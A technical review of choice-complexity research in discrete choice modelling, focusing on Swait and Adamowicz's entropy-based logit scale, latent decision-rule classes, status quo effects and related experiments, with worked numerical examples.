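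The restriction also prevents the model from ranking two pairs by difficulty when they are equally close in utility. Flat D, for example, costs €900 and is 40 minutes from work like flat A, but has 60 m² instead of 50. Its utility is −0.5, the same as that of flat B at €1,100. The choice between A and D therefore has an entropy of 0.58, and the model predicts that 24% of people will take A, the smaller flat at the same rent. It predicts the same share for A in the choice between A and B, where people have to weigh €200 of rent against space and time.

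A flat prior avoids this restriction because its weights differ from those in V, but it can still produce a wrong ranking. On the coding from 0 to 1, flat D scores 1.33 and flat A scores 1, which gives an entropy of 0.68. By this index, the choice between A and D is harder than the choice between A and B, even though choosing between A and D involves no trade-off.

In *Moderate Utility*, He and Natenzon (2023) point out that several earlier theories of choice between two options ignore how differentiated the options are, and their own model lets this vary. *Similarity and Comparison Complexity* (2024) assumes that two options are easier to compare if they share features, for a given difference in value, and if one comes closer to dominating the other.

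### Irrelevant alternatives

Swait and Adamowicz wrote in both 1996 and 1999 that their model keeps the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (2020) notes that IIA is another name for Luce's axiom, under which adding an option does not change the odds between the others.

The odds of B against A in the heteroscedastic logit are exp(μ(V(B) − V(A))). If μ depends only on the person, such as on their education, these odds do not involve any other option and IIA holds. With entropy, μ depends on every option in the set. In the running example, the odds of B against A are 3.19 when the two flats are the only options. Adding flat C lowers the scale from 1.16 to 0.34 and the odds to 1.41. The ordinary logit gives 2.72 in both cases. The authors' claim is therefore true of the general formula with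 a given scale, but false once the scale depends on entropy. Adding an option leaves the odds unchanged only if it doesn't change the scale, as when nobody would take it.

The same holds for their claim of uniform cross-elasticities, which means that changing the price of one option changes the shares of all the others in the same proportion. If the rent of C rises by €200, the share of A grows by 9% and that of B by 16%.

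More generally, multiplying all the weights by a scale that depends on the set makes them depend on the set, and *Predicting Choice with Set-Dependent Aggregation* (2019) shows how such weights can violate IIA when an item is removed. The violation needn't count against the model, because Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, relax Luce's condition to describe people who find it harder to tell items apart in larger menus, which is close to what Swait and Adamowicz wanted to capture.

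Adding an option can also raise the share of an existing one. In the example, 24% of people choose flat A when the only alternative is B, and 26% choose it when C is also available. A random utility model cannot produce this if its errors have the same distribution whatever else is in the set, because A must beat both B and C to be chosen from the larger set but only B to be chosen from the smaller one. Here the third flat makes the choice so much harder that people choose almost at random, which raises the share of the worst option, A.

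Researchers could therefore test the entropy formula with choice sets of different sizes, by adding an option and checking whether the odds between the others change as the formula predicts. Two-option data do not allow this test. In each of the six stated-choice studies in the 1999 paper, every question had the same number of options. Entropy varied within a study only because the options were closer in some sets than in others, so no single study's estimates show how the scale responds to an extra option.

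## What entropy did to error variance in the first data sets (1996–2001)

### A shallow hump in six surveys

Swait and Adamowicz first fitted the entropy model in 1996, to six surveys from their own earlier work. Respondents chose campgrounds, moose hunting sites, ways to travel at a tourist destination, frozen orange juice, consumer loans, or plans that traded off wilderness for caribou against forestry jobs and taxes. Swait and Adamowicz computed entropy from a flat prior and let the scale also vary with cumulative entropy. The likelihood-ratio statistic in the table is twice the gain in log likelihood over the ordinary logit. The p-value is the chance of a gain at least that large if the scale were constant.

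| Survey | Options | Statistic (added parameters) | p-value | θ1 | θ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campgrounds | 6 | 14.8 (4) | 0.005 | 0.295 | −0.156 |
| Caribou | 3 | 6.6 (4) | 0.16 | −0.159 | 0.353 |
| Moose hunting | 3 | 9.6 (4) | 0.048 | 2.042 | −1.735 |
| Tourist travel | 3 | 5.8 (2) | 0.055 | 1.957 | omitted |
| Orange juice | 4 | 9.4 (4) | 0.052 | 0.868 | −0.476 |
| Loans | 4 | 1.4 (2) | 0.50 | 0.108 | omitted |

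At the 5% level, a constant scale is rejected for campgrounds and moose hunting and narrowly not rejected for orange juice and tourist travel. The paper states that a constant scale cannot be rejected in these four surveys and is soundly rejected only for loans, but its own statistics show the reverse, so the wording is probably a slip. The six statistics sum to 47.6 for 20 parameters, well above the 31.4 needed to reject the hypothesis that the scale is constant in all six data sets. That total probably overstates the evidence, because the model treats each person's 8 to 16 answers as independent.

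Three surveys have a positive θ1 and a negative θ2, as Swait and Adamowicz expected, which means that choices are most consistent at intermediate entropy. However, the campground survey is the only one where both estimates are more than two standard errors from zero.

The paper then fitted one model to all the data, with a single θ1 and θ2 but separate weights and cumulative-entropy effects for each survey. Sharing the curve worsened the fit only slightly. The test statistic was 9.4 with 7 degrees of freedom, below the 14.1 needed to reject a common effect. The paper described this result as surprising and suggested that entropy might measure difficulty across very different products.

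The test had little chance of detecting differences between the surveys. The standard error of θ1 is 0.11 for campgrounds but about 0.7 for orange juice and 1.3 for moose hunting, so the smaller surveys are compatible with a wide range of curves. The common estimates, 0.296 and −0.152, are almost the same as those from the campground survey alone. The comparison is also not quite valid, because the common model has squared terms for tourist travel and loans that the separate models omit.

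On the common curve the scale peaks at an entropy of about 1.0, with a 95% confidence band of 0.8 to 1.2. Swait and Adamowicz conclude that choice sets inside this band contribute most to the estimates of taste and that sets well outside it add confusion. But the band only shows how uncertain the location of the peak is, and the curve around the peak is nearly flat. The scale is 1.16 at the peak, 1.12 at an entropy of 0.5 and 1 at zero entropy. If two flats differ by 1 in utility, raising the scale from 1 to 1.16 raises the share of the better flat from 73% to 76%. A choice between two flats has an entropy of at most 0.69, so it always falls below the band.

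The authors use the band to explain the loan survey's result. Its choice sets had entropies between 0.71 and 1.38, close to the peak, so the scale could vary only a little. The other five surveys included much easier choice sets.

The results for cumulative entropy were less regular. In the caribou survey, the scale peaks after one or two questions and then collapses. If every question had an entropy of 1, the scale would be below 0.001 by the eighth question, which implies purely random answers. Swait and Adamowicz attribute this to fatigue from an unfamiliar topic and a long briefing, and suggest that tired respondents may have defaulted to the status quo option. However, this is one of the two surveys with the weakest evidence against a constant scale. For orange juice, they report that respondents learned during the survey. The printed estimates (−0.065 and 0.004) imply instead that the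 scale falls until cumulative entropy reaches about 8, at least halfway through the questionnaire, so either the signs or the interpretation must be wrong.

### The same hunters in the field

The moose hunters had also logged their actual trips in the 1992 season. Each hunter's real choice set was the sites they knew, up to 13, so entropy ranged from 0.007 to 2.565, compared with a maximum of 1.09 in the survey. Letting the scale depend on entropy improved the fit far more for the trips than for the survey, with a statistic of 91.6 for two parameters.

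In the survey data the scale peaked at an entropy of about 0.6, whereas in the trip data it kept rising until about 2.5, close to the highest entropy in the data. Swait and Adamowicz suggest that hunters with high-entropy choice sets may be more experienced and therefore know more sites. If so, entropy in the trip data partly measures knowledge, and the rising scale does not show that adding sites makes hunters' choices more consistent.

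They had hoped that accounting for complexity would let them pool trips and survey answers with one set of weights. Instead, it strengthened the evidence against equal weights, raising the test statistic from 33.8 to 56.6, with 14 degrees of freedom in both cases. They considered the test too strict, however, because the two sets of weights were roughly proportional.

### Ten data sets and the opposite curve

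In their 1999 staff paper, the working version of their 2001 article, Swait and Adamowicz computed entropy from the estimated weights and expected the opposite curve, with error variance highest at moderate entropy. Four of the ten data sets, marked with an asterisk, record actual choices. With two added parameters, a statistic above 5.99 rejects a constant scale.

| Data set | Options | Statistic | θ1 | θ2 | Scale lowest at entropy | Error variance as entropy rises |
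|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yogurt* | 3 | 136.6 | −5.222 | 6.761 | 0.39 | falls |
| Canoeing sites* | 5 | 4.2 | 5.148 | −4.392 | – | no clear effect |
| São Paulo commuting* | 7 | 34.7 | −1.377 | 0.756 | 0.91 | rises, then falls |
| Couriers* | 9 | 82.6 | −0.806 | 0.612 | 0.66 | rises, then falls |
| Apartments | 3 | 14.5 | −1.040 | 1.675 | 0.31 | rises, then falls |
| Moose hunting | 3 | 18.8 | −2.056 | 2.903 | 0.35 | falls |
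| Orange juice | 4 | 88.8 | −3.225 | 2.963 | 0.54 | rises, then falls |
| Orange juice bundles | 4 | 0.5 | −0.237 | 0.161 | – | no clear effect |
| Campgrounds, Atlantic | 6 | 24.2 | −0.128 | 0.166 | 0.39 | falls |
| Campgrounds, West | 6 | 10.3 | −0.112 | 0.123 | 0.46 | falls |

A constant scale fails in eight of the ten data sets. In four of the eight, variance peaks at middling entropy, as Swait and Adamowicz expected, and in the other four it falls throughout. The two groups differ less than this suggests, because all eight have a negative θ1 and a positive θ2, which gives each fitted variance curve a peak. Where variance falls throughout, the data contain no choice sets with entropy below that peak. Swait and Adamowicz suggest that those studies may have lacked easy questions. They also suggest that the decline may be real, either because people try harder as questions get more complex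 or because errors shrink as the options become more alike.

Similar options can have different errors, though. Flat A and flat B at €1,300 have the same systematic utility, but a renter may care strongly about something the researcher left out, such as the neighbourhood.

A narrow range of entropy may also explain the missing effect for canoeing, where estimated entropy ran only from 1.04 to 1.32 and the maximum possible was 1.61. It cannot explain the result for the orange juice bundles, where entropy covered nearly the whole possible range.

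### Why there is no common law

Nine of the ten data sets share the same signs for θ1 and θ2, so the direction of the effect is more consistent than in the 1996 surveys, but its size varies much more. The scale grows about 31-fold for yogurt and 1.4-fold for the Atlantic campgrounds between the entropy at which it is lowest and the theoretical maximum entropy. The values of θ1 for yogurt and couriers are more than ten standard errors apart, so a test like the one in 1996 would almost certainly have rejected a common curve.

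The two papers report conflicting results from what appear to be the same survey answers. Both give a log likelihood of −692.9 for the ordinary logit on the moose hunting survey. With flat-prior entropy, the scale is highest at an entropy of about 0.59 and falls as the options become closer. With entropy from the estimated weights, the scale is lowest at about 0.35 and rises steeply from there. The 1996 estimates for this survey are imprecise and come from a model that includes cumulative entropy, so random error might account for some of the difference. The 1999 version fits better, by 4.6 units of log likelihood with two fewer parameters.

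Because the two indexes can rank the same questions in different orders, we may learn little about one from a curve for the other. Both papers support the claim that the scale varies between choice sets, but neither establishes how it varies with difficulty. The 1996 advice to favour entropies of 0.8 to 1.2 doesn't apply to the 1999 estimates. For orange juice in 1999, the scale is 0.51 at an entropy of 0.8 and 1.49 at 1.2, and it keeps rising beyond that.

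Neither paper reports the estimated weights, so readers cannot check whether allowing the scale to vary changed the results people usually want, such as the money value of an attribute.

### Orange juice, worked through

In the orange juice estimates, the scale is the exponential of −3.225H + 2.963H², where H is entropy. The scale falls from 1 at zero entropy to a minimum of 0.42 at H = 3.225 / (2 × 2.963) = 0.54, where the error variance is 9.5, nearly six times its value at zero entropy. The scale returns to 1 at H = 1.09 and would reach 3.4 at H = ln 4 = 1.386, where all four juices are equally good.

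Suppose one juice leads three equally good rivals by some amount of utility.

| Lead | Entropy | Scale μ | Predicted share of the leader | Share if μ were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.36 | 2.98 | 60% | 35% |
| 1 | 1.27 | 1.97 | 70% | 48% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 54% | 71% |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 54% | 87% |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 92% | 98% |

The model predicts that a juice with a lead of 1 sells better than one with a lead of 3, so improving the best product would lose it nearly a quarter of its buyers. People might choose less carefully when a question looks easy, but it is hard to believe they would be this careless. The survey may have contained few choice sets with this exact pattern, so the prediction could be an artefact of fitting a quadratic to the data. It could also come from differences in taste between respondents rather than from complexity, because the fitted scale is high where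 utilities are close and low where they are further apart, and differences in taste can produce the same pattern.

### Estimating the scale near a tie

The value of 3.4 at ln 4 deserves the least trust of all, because answers to near-ties contain almost no information about the scale. If someone chooses option i, the log likelihood of that answer is μV(i) − ln[exp(μV(1)) + … + exp(μV(J))]. Its derivative with respect to ln μ is μ(V(i) − V̄), where V̄ is the average utility weighted by the choice probabilities. The expected square of this derivative is the information that one answer provides about ln μ:

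information = μ² × ΣP(j)(V(j) − V̄)²

The sum is the variance of systematic utility within the choice set, and it is zero when all the options have the same V. Danthurebandara and colleagues derive the full information matrix for the entropy model, and its entries for θ1 and θ2 reduce to this variance multiplied by powers of H.

With two options, the information is μ²P(A)P(B)(V(B) − V(A))². The last column of the table gives the number of answers needed to estimate the scale with a standard error of about 10%, assuming the weights are known and the true scale is 1.

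| Rent of flat B | V(B) − V(A) | Entropy | Share of B if μ = 0.5 | Share of B if μ = 2 | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1,260 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 52% | 60% | 10,100 |
| €1,200 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 56% | 73% | 1,700 |
| €1,100 | 1 | 0.58 | 62% | 88% | 510 |
| €900 | 2 | 0.37 | 73% | 98% | 240 |
| €700 | 3 | 0.19 | 82% | over 99% | 250 |

Questions with a clear but not overwhelming winner are the most informative. The closest question in the table takes about 40 times as many answers to provide the same information.

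The orange juice data set has 1,120 answers. When one option leads three equal rivals by 0.2 in utility, the entropy is 1.38. Estimating the scale with a 10% standard error would then require about 12,000 answers at a scale of 1, or more than 900 even at the scale of 3.3 that the estimates imply there. Swait and Adamowicz describe entropies of 1.00 to 1.25 as the extreme range for this study, and the fitted scale at 1.25 is 1.8. The rise in scale from 0.42 to about 1.8 can be based on real differences between choice sets, since one of four options can lead clearly even when entropy is high. Above an entropy of about 1.25, the curve is mostly an extrapolation of the quadratic.

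For this reason, choice data can hardly test the expectation that errors shrink when the options are almost identical. Bliemer, Rose and Chorus (2017), in *Detecting dominance in stated choice data and accounting for dominance-based scale differences*, expect a very low scale, and so large errors, for identical options because people then choose more or less at random, but an even split of choices fits both expectations.

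Swait and Adamowicz sensibly recommend against surveys made up only of very close choices. They would include some simpler trade-offs, which make it easier to separate the scale from the weights.

### Later use of the entropy scale

Bliemer and colleagues tested how people answer very easy questions, which the 1996 and 1999 curves treat in opposite ways. They object that entropy is near its maximum for a choice between a 10-minute and an 11-minute route at the same price, even though that choice involves no trade-off.

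In their online survey, 360 people each answered 16 questions about two routes. One question offered two 15-minute routes at $2 and $3. Using the weights the researchers assumed when designing the survey, a logit model predicted that 23% of people would take the more expensive route, but about 1% did. Another question offered a 10-minute route at $4 and a 20-minute route at $1. The model predicted that 17% would take the faster route, and 21% did. The second question had lower entropy (0.46 against 0.54), so by that measure it was easier, yet it divided people far more. The weights were assumed rather than estimated, so the exact entropies are uncertain, but small errors in the weights could not explain so large a contrast. Bliemer and colleagues therefore replaced entropy with a measure based on how much worse an option is than the others on each attribute.

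Other researchers have used the entropy scale without retesting its shape. Danthurebandara and colleagues searched for survey designs suited to values of θ1 and θ2 from the 2001 article. In simulations with three options per question, the designs that allowed for complexity reduced the error in the estimated weights by about 35% on average. But the simulated respondents followed the same entropy formula, so the gain depends on real respondents doing so too. A Universidad de Chile working paper that Ruiz-Tagle co-wrote applies the 2001 model to further data and again estimates the entropy index and the weights together. Bliemer (2024) suggested an entropy term for the scale to a user of a choice-experiment forum who wanted to account for differences in task complexity.

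## Hard tasks and changes of decision rule (1974–2022)

A lower scale makes answers more random, but the logit formula predicts an even split for an exact tie at any scale. Two decades before choice modellers began to estimate how the scale varies, a psychologist tested this prediction and found that most people settle ties by a rule.

### Ties settled by the more important attribute

In *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives*, Slovic (1974) had people make two options equally valuable to them and later choose between the two. In one task, the options were two baseball players described only by home runs and batting average, for example 20 home runs and .286 against 26 home runs and .274. Participants saw three of the four numbers and filled in the fourth so that both players were worth the same to their teams. If people settle ties at random, they should choose each player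 about equally often. Slovic expected them to choose the player who was better on the more important attribute, because that choice is easy to make and to justify. In a pilot survey, 12 of 14 people considered batting average more important than home runs.

In the first experiment, 41 students made estimates that equated two players, and did the same for two teams, each described by its win rates against the top and bottom teams of the league. They ranked the players and teams three weeks later and again a week after that, among other items that made the estimates harder to remember.

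| | Better on the more important attribute ranked higher both times | Different order each time | Other option ranked higher both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 22 | 13 | 6 |
| Teams | 26 | 10 | 5 |
| Expected from random choice | 10.25 | 20.5 | 10.25 |

In the second experiment, 101 students chose between two options in each of ten pairs and rated which attribute was more important to them. On average, 78% chose the option that was better on that attribute. The share ranged from 64% for athletes, whose two attributes the students rated as almost equally important, to 88% for gift packages of cash and coupons. A week later, 80% gave the same answer again, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. A choice between two options of equal utility has an entropy of 0.69, but shares of 78% and 22% give 0.53.

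MacCrimmon and Siu had objected that filling in a blank is hard and does not motivate people to think carefully. In the third experiment, Slovic therefore had 14 smokers draw curves through combinations of money and cigarettes that they valued equally, and based part of their pay on these curves to encourage care. He excluded five people whose curves depended heavily on whether the starting point was money or cigarettes. Five of the other nine took the option with more money in 96 of 112 choices between points on their own curves. One usually took more cigarettes, one favoured a particular point on each curve, and two showed no consistent preference.

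Slovic recognised that both methods could leave the options unequal, because people might give the more important attribute too little weight when equating them. In the last experiment, he therefore skipped matching and told 11 staff members of his institute that two typists were equally good overall, one being faster and the other neater. Ten chose the neater one. He then interviewed six more employees and corrected them whenever they reinterpreted the question in a way that made the typists unequal. Five chose the neater typist, and one suggested a coin flip instead of choosing.

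These experiments are good evidence against random choice at a tie, but they do not show that difficulty caused people to use the rule. That would require comparing the ties with easier pairs, which Slovic did not do. People may always give the more important attribute more weight when choosing than when filling in a blank. If so, a logit model with constant weights, estimated from choices, would fit their answers well, and the pairs would not be ties under those weights.

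### Decision rules as sets of weights

Swait and Adamowicz made this comparison in their 1997 staff paper by treating each decision rule as a set of weights. A renter who ignores size gives it a weight of zero. Weights can also represent a rule of comparing options on one attribute at a time, starting with the most important. If each of three attributes has only a good and a bad level, and their weights are 4, 2 and 1, the option that is better on the most important attribute always has the higher total, because the other two weights add up to only 3. Golek (2005), in *Designs for Stated Preference Experiments*, used the same idea to plan surveys, choosing the assumed weights to represent different decision strategies.

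Swait and Adamowicz assume that each answer comes from one of several classes, which the researcher cannot observe. Each class has its own weights and a scale of 1. The same person can be in one class for one question and in another for the next. Class membership depends on a score:

Y = α1·H + α2·H² + α3·ψ + α4·ψ² + α5·H·ψ + ν

Here H is the entropy of the question, calculated from a flat prior, ψ is cumulative entropy, and ν is a random error with a logistic distribution. With three classes, an answer belongs to class 1 if Y is at most 0, to class 2 if Y is between 0 and a cut-off τ, and to class 3 if Y is above τ. If Ȳ is the score without its random error and G(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the probabilities of the classes are

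W(1) = G(−Ȳ)

W(2) = G(τ − Ȳ) − G(−Ȳ)

W(3) = 1 − G(τ − Ȳ)

The probability that a respondent chooses option i is the average of the three classes' logit probabilities, weighted by W:

P(i) = W(1)·P(i | 1) + W(2)·P(i | 2) + W(3)·P(i | 3)

The researcher estimates the weights, the cut-off and the α parameters together. The method needs only the answers, and Swait and Adamowicz see this as an advantage over interviews and eye-tracking, which may change how people decide.

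Because the classes are ordered, a rising score moves answers from class 1 through class 2 to class 3. Class 2 can therefore keep about the same share while class 1's share falls and class 3's rises.

### How many classes

The data came from a survey on frozen orange juice. The juices varied in brand (McCain's, Minute Maid, Old South or generic), grade, sweetness, package size and price ($1.30 or $1.60). Each question offered two of these juices and a third that stayed the same, a sweetened grade C juice at $1.00. Some questions also let respondents buy nothing. The 280 respondents were regular grocery shoppers. Each was asked 16 questions, and 3,942 choices remained after missing answers were excluded.

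Swait and Adamowicz chose the number of classes by two information criteria, which fall as a model fits the data better and rise with extra parameters, so lower values are better. The last column of the table uses the standard formula for the consistent criterion, CAIC, which adds ln N + 1 for each parameter, or about 9.3 with N = 3,942 answers.

| Classes | Parameters | AIC | CAIC as printed | CAIC by the standard formula |
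|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 7,472.8 | 7,462.7 | 7,618 |
| 2 | 45 | 7,385.4 | 7,365.2 | 7,713 |
| 3 | 66 | 7,289.6 | 7,267.3 | 7,770 |
| 4 | 87 | 7,301.8 | 7,277.4 | 7,935 |

Three classes fit the answers much better than one, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 275 for 46 extra parameters. The printed AIC and CAIC both favour three classes, but the printed CAIC penalises each extra class by only about 40, less than the AIC does, although the CAIC should be stricter. Under the standard CAIC formula, the ordinary one-class logit is best.

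### A sign that changes the conclusion

The estimated coefficients in the score are −3.479 for entropy, 3.052 for its square, 0.176 for cumulative entropy, −0.012 for its square and −0.004 for the product of entropy and cumulative entropy. The cut-off τ is 0.708. Swait and Adamowicz interpret class 3 as using a compensatory rule and class 1 as using a simplified rule based on brand and sweetness. They conclude that respondents move from class 3 towards class 1 as questions get harder.

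The printed formula and estimates imply the opposite. At the first question, raising entropy from 0.6 to 1.2 raises Ȳ from −0.99 to 0.22 and lowers the share of class 1 from 0.73 to 0.45, so respondents would use more of the information when the question is harder. In the paper's text and graphs, class 1 instead shrinks until entropy reaches about 0.6 and then grows, while class 2 stays almost constant. Reversing the sign of Ȳ gives exactly this pattern, so the printed signs are probably wrong. The table uses the reversed sign.

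| Entropy of the question | Cumulative entropy | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 1.2 | 8 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 1.2 | 15 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

With this correction, class 1 is common in both very easy and very hard questions. This is plausible, since someone can also ignore most of the attributes when one option is clearly best.

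The effect of earlier questions is less regular than the paper suggests. The combined effect of the cumulative-entropy terms peaks when cumulative entropy is about 7, roughly halfway through the questionnaire, and returns to zero at nearly 15, about the level before the last question. The estimates therefore predict almost the same mix of classes for the last question as for the first, although Swait and Adamowicz expect respondents to simplify as they tire. The paper's graph of the effect stops at 8, just past the peak.

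Three options can have an entropy of at most ln 3 (about 1.10), so every question with higher entropy had a fourth option, buying nothing. The shift to class 1 at high entropy may therefore partly reflect how people respond to the option not to buy.

### What the three classes look like

Swait and Adamowicz name the classes after the attributes whose weights are statistically significant. In class 3, every kind of attribute has at least some significant weights. In class 2, the significant weights are those on package size for Minute Maid and on sweetness, package size and price for the generic juice. Swait and Adamowicz describe class 1 as relying on brand and sweetness.

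Each brand has its own sweetness weight, so a brand's constant is its average utility over the sweetened and unsweetened versions and cannot be interpreted without that weight. The table combines the constant and the sweetness weight, with grade, package size and price at the midpoint of their two levels.

| Juice | Class 1, unsweetened | Class 1, sweetened | Class 3, unsweetened | Class 3, sweetened |
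|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCain's | 0.4 | −6.2 | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| Minute Maid | 1.0 | −10.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Old South | 0.9 | −11.3 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Generic | 1.3 | −11.9 | −3.9 | −2.0 |

People in class 1 almost never take a sweetened juice. Among unsweetened juices, the brands' utilities differ by less than 1, and the generic has the highest. Raising the price of a generic juice from $1.30 to $1.60 lowers its utility by 2.2 in class 1 and by 2.4 in class 3, so people in class 1 are almost as sensitive to its price as people in class 3. Grade also matters to people in class 1. These weights suggest that they first reject sweetened juices and then weigh up the rest, which does not fit the label of a brand-based rule.

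Swait and Adamowicz suggest that respondents facing hard questions may set a minimum standard of "unsweetened and not generic". The class 1 weights support the "unsweetened" part of this rule, but the strong dislike of generic juice appears in class 3, which they call compensatory.

Class 2 is even harder to interpret. The sweetness weight for Old South is −11.0, with a t-statistic that rounds to zero, so its standard error is above 200. This estimate can't show whether people ignored the attribute. Such estimates often arise when hardly anyone in a class chooses a certain kind of option, because almost any large negative weight then fits the data equally well. Class 2 also accounts for only about a sixth of the answers, roughly 630, and the model estimates 20 weights from them.

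### Different rules, different scales or different people

Selecting attributes by statistical significance can also make a difference in scale look like a difference in decision rule. Suppose easy questions give weights for rent, size and commute with t-statistics of 2.5, 3.3 and 2.5. If the scale halves in hard questions while the standard errors stay about the same, the t-statistics fall to 1.25, 1.65 and 1.25, and none of the attributes is still significant. An analyst might conclude that people ignored all three attributes, although they used the same weights with more noise.

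A change of scale alone does not explain the orange juice results, however, because it multiplies all the weights by the same positive number and so cannot change their signs. The sweetness weight for the generic juice is 0.9 in class 3 and −6.6 in class 1, and the weight for Old South also changes sign. This is the best evidence in the paper that the classes differ in more than noise.

The classes could still be different kinds of people. Some shoppers may never buy sweetened juice, however easy the question, while others like it. The model draws a class separately for each answer, so it cannot represent someone who stays in one class throughout, and it treats each person's 14 or so answers as independent. A fixed mix of people would not by itself explain why class shares vary with entropy, and the entropy terms have t-statistics of −4.6 and 3.9. But those statistics assume that the answers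 are independent, and entropy is related to other features of the questions, such as the option to buy nothing.

A better test would compare the three-class model with two simpler models on the same data, one in which each person stays in a single class and one in which the weights are constant and the scale depends on entropy. The staff paper compares only models with different numbers of classes. In 1996 the same researchers had reported that complexity affects the error variance rather than the weights. They now reported that it affects the weights, without testing one model against the other.

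Swait and Adamowicz acknowledge that they estimated only the probability of each class at each question, and that their results suggest switching but do not directly support it. The abstract of the 2001 article is also more cautious, placing the choice of strategy "within a maintained compensatory framework" and describing changes in aggregate preferences. Those changes could come from people changing their decision rule or from a change in the mix of people who find a question hard.

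### Keeping things as they are

Respondents can also avoid a difficult question by choosing the current situation, or status quo, which many surveys include as an option. Boxall, Adamowicz and Moon (2009), in *Complexity in choice experiments*, examined two choice experiments that offered this option. They measured complexity by how many attributes changed from the current situation, singly or several at once, and by the position of the question in the series. Respondents chose the status quo more often as complexity increased, and their age and education also affected this choice.

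Task complexity can distort the money values that governments and companies estimate from choice surveys. If someone keeps the current situation because the trade-offs are too tiring to assess, a standard model treats that choice as dislike of the proposed changes and undervalues them. Lanz and Provins (2015), in *Using discrete choice experiments to regulate the provision of water services*, raise the same concern about surveys that utilities use to justify their prices.

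The effect of a larger choice set is less clear. In *Complexity-induced Status Quo Effects in Discrete Choice Experiments for Environmental Valutation*, Oehlmann, Weller and Meyerhoff (2014) divided respondents into 16 groups whose surveys differed in the number of questions, options, attributes and attribute levels and in the range of the levels. They also measured complexity by entropy and the number of level changes. In a later article on this work, *Uncovering context-induced status quo effects in choice experiments*, Oehlmann, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2017) found that people chose the status quo more often when they had more questions to answer and when the levels covered a wider range, but less often when there were more options. According to the Thünen Institute's summary, a larger set is more likely to contain something a respondent wants, and people also chose the status quo more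 often when the options were similar.

Entropy rises both when equally good options are added and when the options become more similar. Adding such options made people less likely to keep the status quo, while greater similarity made them more likely to keep it, so a single coefficient on entropy cannot describe both effects.

An ordinary logit predicts both results even if nobody avoids hard questions. Suppose staying in the current flat has a utility of 0 and two offers have a utility of 0.5 each. Then 23% stay. A third offer of 0.5 lowers this to 17%. If there are only two offers, with utilities of 1.5 and −0.5, their average is still 0.5 but only 16% stay, because one of them is now more attractive. To show that people avoid hard questions, researchers therefore have to find more status quo choices than the utilities predict.

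Increased noise would instead lower the share of a status quo that is already the best option, because noise moves every option towards an equal share. If staying has a utility of 0 and both offers have −1, 58% stay, and halving the scale lowers this to 45%. A lower scale therefore cannot explain a rise in that share when the question gets harder.

In laboratory experiments, Dean (2008, *Status Quo Bias in Large and Small Choice Sets*) found that people behaved as if they were avoiding a decision when the choice set was large. In small sets, models based on fixed preferences explained their behaviour better. In the German survey, by contrast, people chose the status quo less often when they had more options. The two findings are compatible if extra options can help or burden people, depending on how good the options are.

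### A logit model of putting off the choice

Gerasimou (2021), in *The Decision-Conflict Logit*, gives a formula for this balance. He gives an example from medicine: doctors who would have prescribed a drug when it was the only one available prescribed nothing when they had to choose between two. In his model, each option a has a positive value u(a), which corresponds to exp(V), and the probability of choosing it from a set A is

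P(a) = u(a) / [sum of u(b) over all options b in A + D(A)]

D(A) is the difficulty of the whole set, and it is zero if there is only one option. The person puts off the choice with the remaining probability, which is D(A) divided by the same total. An extra option makes delay more likely only if it raises the difficulty by a larger percentage than it raises the total value of the options.

One version, the quadratic logit, describes a hesitant person who evaluates the options twice and chooses one only if it wins both times. The probability of choosing an option is its ordinary logit probability squared, and the person puts off the choice with probability 1 minus the sum of these squares. Like entropy, the probability of putting off the choice is zero when one option is certain to win and highest when all are equally likely. The table applies the quadratic logit to the flats, with a flat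 E that is like flat B but costs €500.

| Flats on offer | Entropy | Probability of putting off the choice |
|---|---|---|
| A and B at €1,300 | 0.69 | 50% |
| A and B at €1,100 | 0.58 | 39% |
| A and B at €700 | 0.19 | 9% |
| A, B at €1,100, and C | 1.02 | 62% |
| A, B at €1,100, and E | 0.27 | 12% |

Adding a third flat makes delay much more likely if the flat is about as good as B, and much less likely if it is much better. Gerasimou calls this a roller-coaster effect and cites studies in which people bought more often from an assortment that contained one dominant product.

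In other versions of the model, difficulty depends on the difference in utility between two options, and a smaller difference makes delay more likely. These versions also predict that people choose more readily if both options improve by the same amount, since both become more attractive while the difference stays the same. Such an improvement does not change entropy, which depends only on differences in V.

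The decision-conflict logit also differs from the entropy scale in how difficulty affects the odds between two real options. In Gerasimou's model, difficulty makes people less likely to choose anything but does not change those odds. In the earlier example, adding flat C cut the odds of B against A by more than half under the entropy scale, but it would leave them unchanged in this model. A survey that lets respondents put off the choice could therefore distinguish avoidance from noise by comparing these odds in small and large sets.

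### Four attributes or eight

Laboratory experiments can test for a change of rule more directly, because the experimenter controls the weights. Pachur (2022), in *Strategy selection in decisions from givens*, asked 80 people which diamond was more valuable in each of 120 pairs. The diamonds had four or eight attributes, each with a good or a bad level, and the screen showed how important each attribute was.

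Pachur compared three rules. Two are compensatory, with one adding up the importance weights of the good levels and the other counting the good levels. The third, take-the-best, uses only the most important attribute on which the diamonds differ. Suppose four attributes have weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and one diamond is better only on the first. Take-the-best picks that diamond, whereas the weighted sum picks the other, by 2.1 to 0.9. He assigned each person to the rule that best explained their choices and response times, or to guessing, and estimated how often people made an error in applying their rule.

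| | Number of people | Compensatory rule | Take-the-best | Median error rate, compensatory rule | Median error rate, take-the-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, four attributes | 40 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Experiment 1, eight attributes | 40 | 50% | 45% | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Experiment 2, four attributes | 80 | 90% | 1% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Experiment 2, eight attributes | 80 | 79% | 10% | 0.29 | 0.14 |

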